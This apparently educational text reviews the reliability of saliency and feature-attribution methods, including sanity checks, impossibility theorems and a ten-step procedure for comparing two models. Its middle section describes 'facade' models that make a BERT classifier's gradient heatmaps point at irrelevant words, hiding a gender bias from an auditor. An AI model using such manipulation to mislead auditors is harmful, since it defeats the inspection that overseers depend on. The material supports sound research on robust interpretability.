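The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights were left, and compared the new map with the original after each step. The plain gradient map changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random, so its map cannot help explain what a model has learned.

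The second test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network had learned no real relationship between images and labels, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient maps again changed, but the guided maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the object after many layers had become random, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the outline remains because the input dominates the product. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient, so even random gradients reproduce the shape of the picture.

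If two models both give rare words long embeddings, their unsigned gradient × input maps may agree on rare words even if their gradients are unrelated. Signed values are safer for measuring agreement between models.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), shows that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the data. Its experiments use images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. For instance, one network learns to name the shape and another the digit. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's label, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. On these tasks, the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. Results from images may therefore not carry over to text.

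An untrained network is still a useful control for text, particularly for recurrent networks, because its map shows the pattern that the architecture produces before any learning. If the map of an untrained LSTM autoencoder also fades with distance, the fading in the trained network's map is weak evidence that its decoder has shifted from the source to the prefix. The fading in the two maps would have to match closely, though, because training also changes the gates that control how fast gradients fade.

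### Misleading gradients in an accurate model

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, built models whose predictions stay the same while their gradients point to irrelevant words. They started with BERT, a Transformer that reads text in both directions, which they had trained for tasks such as sentiment classification. They then trained a second, smaller Transformer, which they call a facade model, with two goals. Its output should favour no class, and its gradients should be large on a chosen part of the input, either the first word or common words such as "the" and "of". Finally, they added the outputs of the two models:

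merged output = original output + facade output

The facade adds almost nothing to the prediction, but its gradients are much larger than the other model's. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the facade's gradients dominate the combined gradient. A function can have steep slopes even when its value changes little, as in the sine example for SmoothGrad.

The merged sentiment model made the same prediction as the original in 99 per cent of cases. The table shows how often the first word had the highest attribution.

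| Model | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Merged | 99.5% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| Merged, after training the original to have small gradients | 99.7% | 98.9% | 47.8% |

Wang and colleagues divided each attribution by the sum of its row, so normalisation does not prevent the manipulation. The effect was weaker for question answering, where gradient × input ranked the first word highest in 49 per cent of cases. The manipulation also worked on an LSTM, raising that share from 2 to 81 per cent.

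The facade affected integrated gradients least, probably because this method measures the net change in the output between the baseline and the input. For the facade, that change is close to zero, even if its gradients are large along the way. The last row of the table shows the limit of this resistance.

In another experiment, the original model classified biographies as surgeons' or physicians'. It relied heavily on gender because the training data had few female surgeons or male physicians. Gradient × input gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15 per cent more attribution than the average token before merging, and 56 per cent less after. An auditor who looked only at the merged model's heatmap could conclude that the model had no gender bias.

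Wang and colleagues describe this as a worst case and point out that methods that don't use gradients, such as replacing words, are unaffected. Others have found separate ways to fool some of those methods, but it is unclear whether one model could fool them all. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. Fine-tuning or distilling a suspect model might remove the manipulation, but it would also change the model, so a new heatmap would not establish what was hidden in the old one.

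The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) distinguishes between cooperative settings, where the people who provide an explanation and those who use it both want it to be accurate, and adversarial ones, where the provider may prefer to hide the real reason, as when a lender explains a refusal. Researchers who compare models they trained themselves are in a cooperative setting and have no reason to fear a facade. The experiment is still relevant to them because it shows that two models can agree on 99 per cent of predictions and have completely different gradient maps. A difference between maps is therefore not enough to show that the models rely on different words.

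### Impossibility theorems

Choosing a method with better mathematical properties does not remove the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) covers methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which satisfy completeness (the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linearity. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

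The theorem concerns questions about a model's behaviour near a given input, such as whether raising an input value would raise or lower the output. For any two possible answers to such a question, there are two models, one for each answer, that have exactly the same attribution. A person who sees only the attribution cannot tell the models apart, so in the worst case no rule based on it does better than guessing.

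A case with one input shows how this works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two functions:

- f(x) = x, which rises all the way.
- h(x) = 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x after that, which rises to 1.5 and then falls.

The functions f and h both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for both. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers h, which the plain gradient shows with values of 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always correctly shows whether a small enough change raises or lowers a function. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because they also depend on how the function behaves near the baseline, far from the input.

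The theorem covers any model class flexible enough to include such bent functions, including neural networks. It describes the worst case, so attributions could be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

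None of these experiments used text. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that inputs vary continuously, although they expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Readers of a text heatmap also usually want to know what would happen if a word were different, rather than if an embedding changed slightly. The plain gradient isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of a change that large either.

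*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because a simple list of attributions obviously cannot describe a highly complex function. This seems to understate the result, since the example above needs only two straight pieces. The paper adds its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones. For text, this would mean scoring a phrase, or all mentions of a name, as a unit.

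Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They prove that this works if the output cannot change too abruptly, but it can take a large number of runs. In their example with ten inputs, detecting sensitivity with over 90 per cent reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs. For text, heatmaps can reduce that number by suggesting which words to alter first.

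### A procedure for comparing two models

The following steps combine these precautions to test, for example, whether model A relies more than model B on text over 500 words back.

1. Write the question as a change to the input. Here it could be how much the preference for the correct word falls when a relevant word over 500 words back becomes a different word of the same kind.
2. Collect a few hundred texts that neither model saw in training, as far as anyone can check. Make both models score the same output words after the same prefix instead of letting each write its own text.
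3. Choose one alternative for each output word and use the difference in log-probability between the two as the target score for both models.
4. Compute signed maps with at least two methods, for example gradient × input and integrated gradients. Record the baseline, and use propagation rules suited to each architecture where plain gradients are known to fail.
5. Combine tokens into words, set aside special markers, and measure distances in words.
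6. Compute the summary chosen in advance, such as the share of the positive contributions that comes from more than 500 words back. Report the total contribution as well.
7. Repeat the calculation on copies of both models with random weights. If the untrained copies differ as much as the trained models do, the difference may come from the architecture's effect on gradients.
8. Run a perturbation test on each model separately. If a method finds important words in A but does no better than chance in B, its maps cannot support a comparison.
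9. Average the difference for each text, and compare it with the variation between training runs if several are available. Otherwise, limit the conclusion to the two models tested.
10. Make the change from step 1 in both models, with the same replacement words, and measure the target score again. Repeat this with a second set of replacements. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what takes the place of the removed input, and a comparison of models could be just as sensitive.

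If the maps and the replacements both favour A, there is good evidence that A relies more on the distant text. If only the maps favour A, the models' gradients differ, and one of the causes above may explain the difference. If only the replacements favour A, they take precedence because they measure the relevant change.
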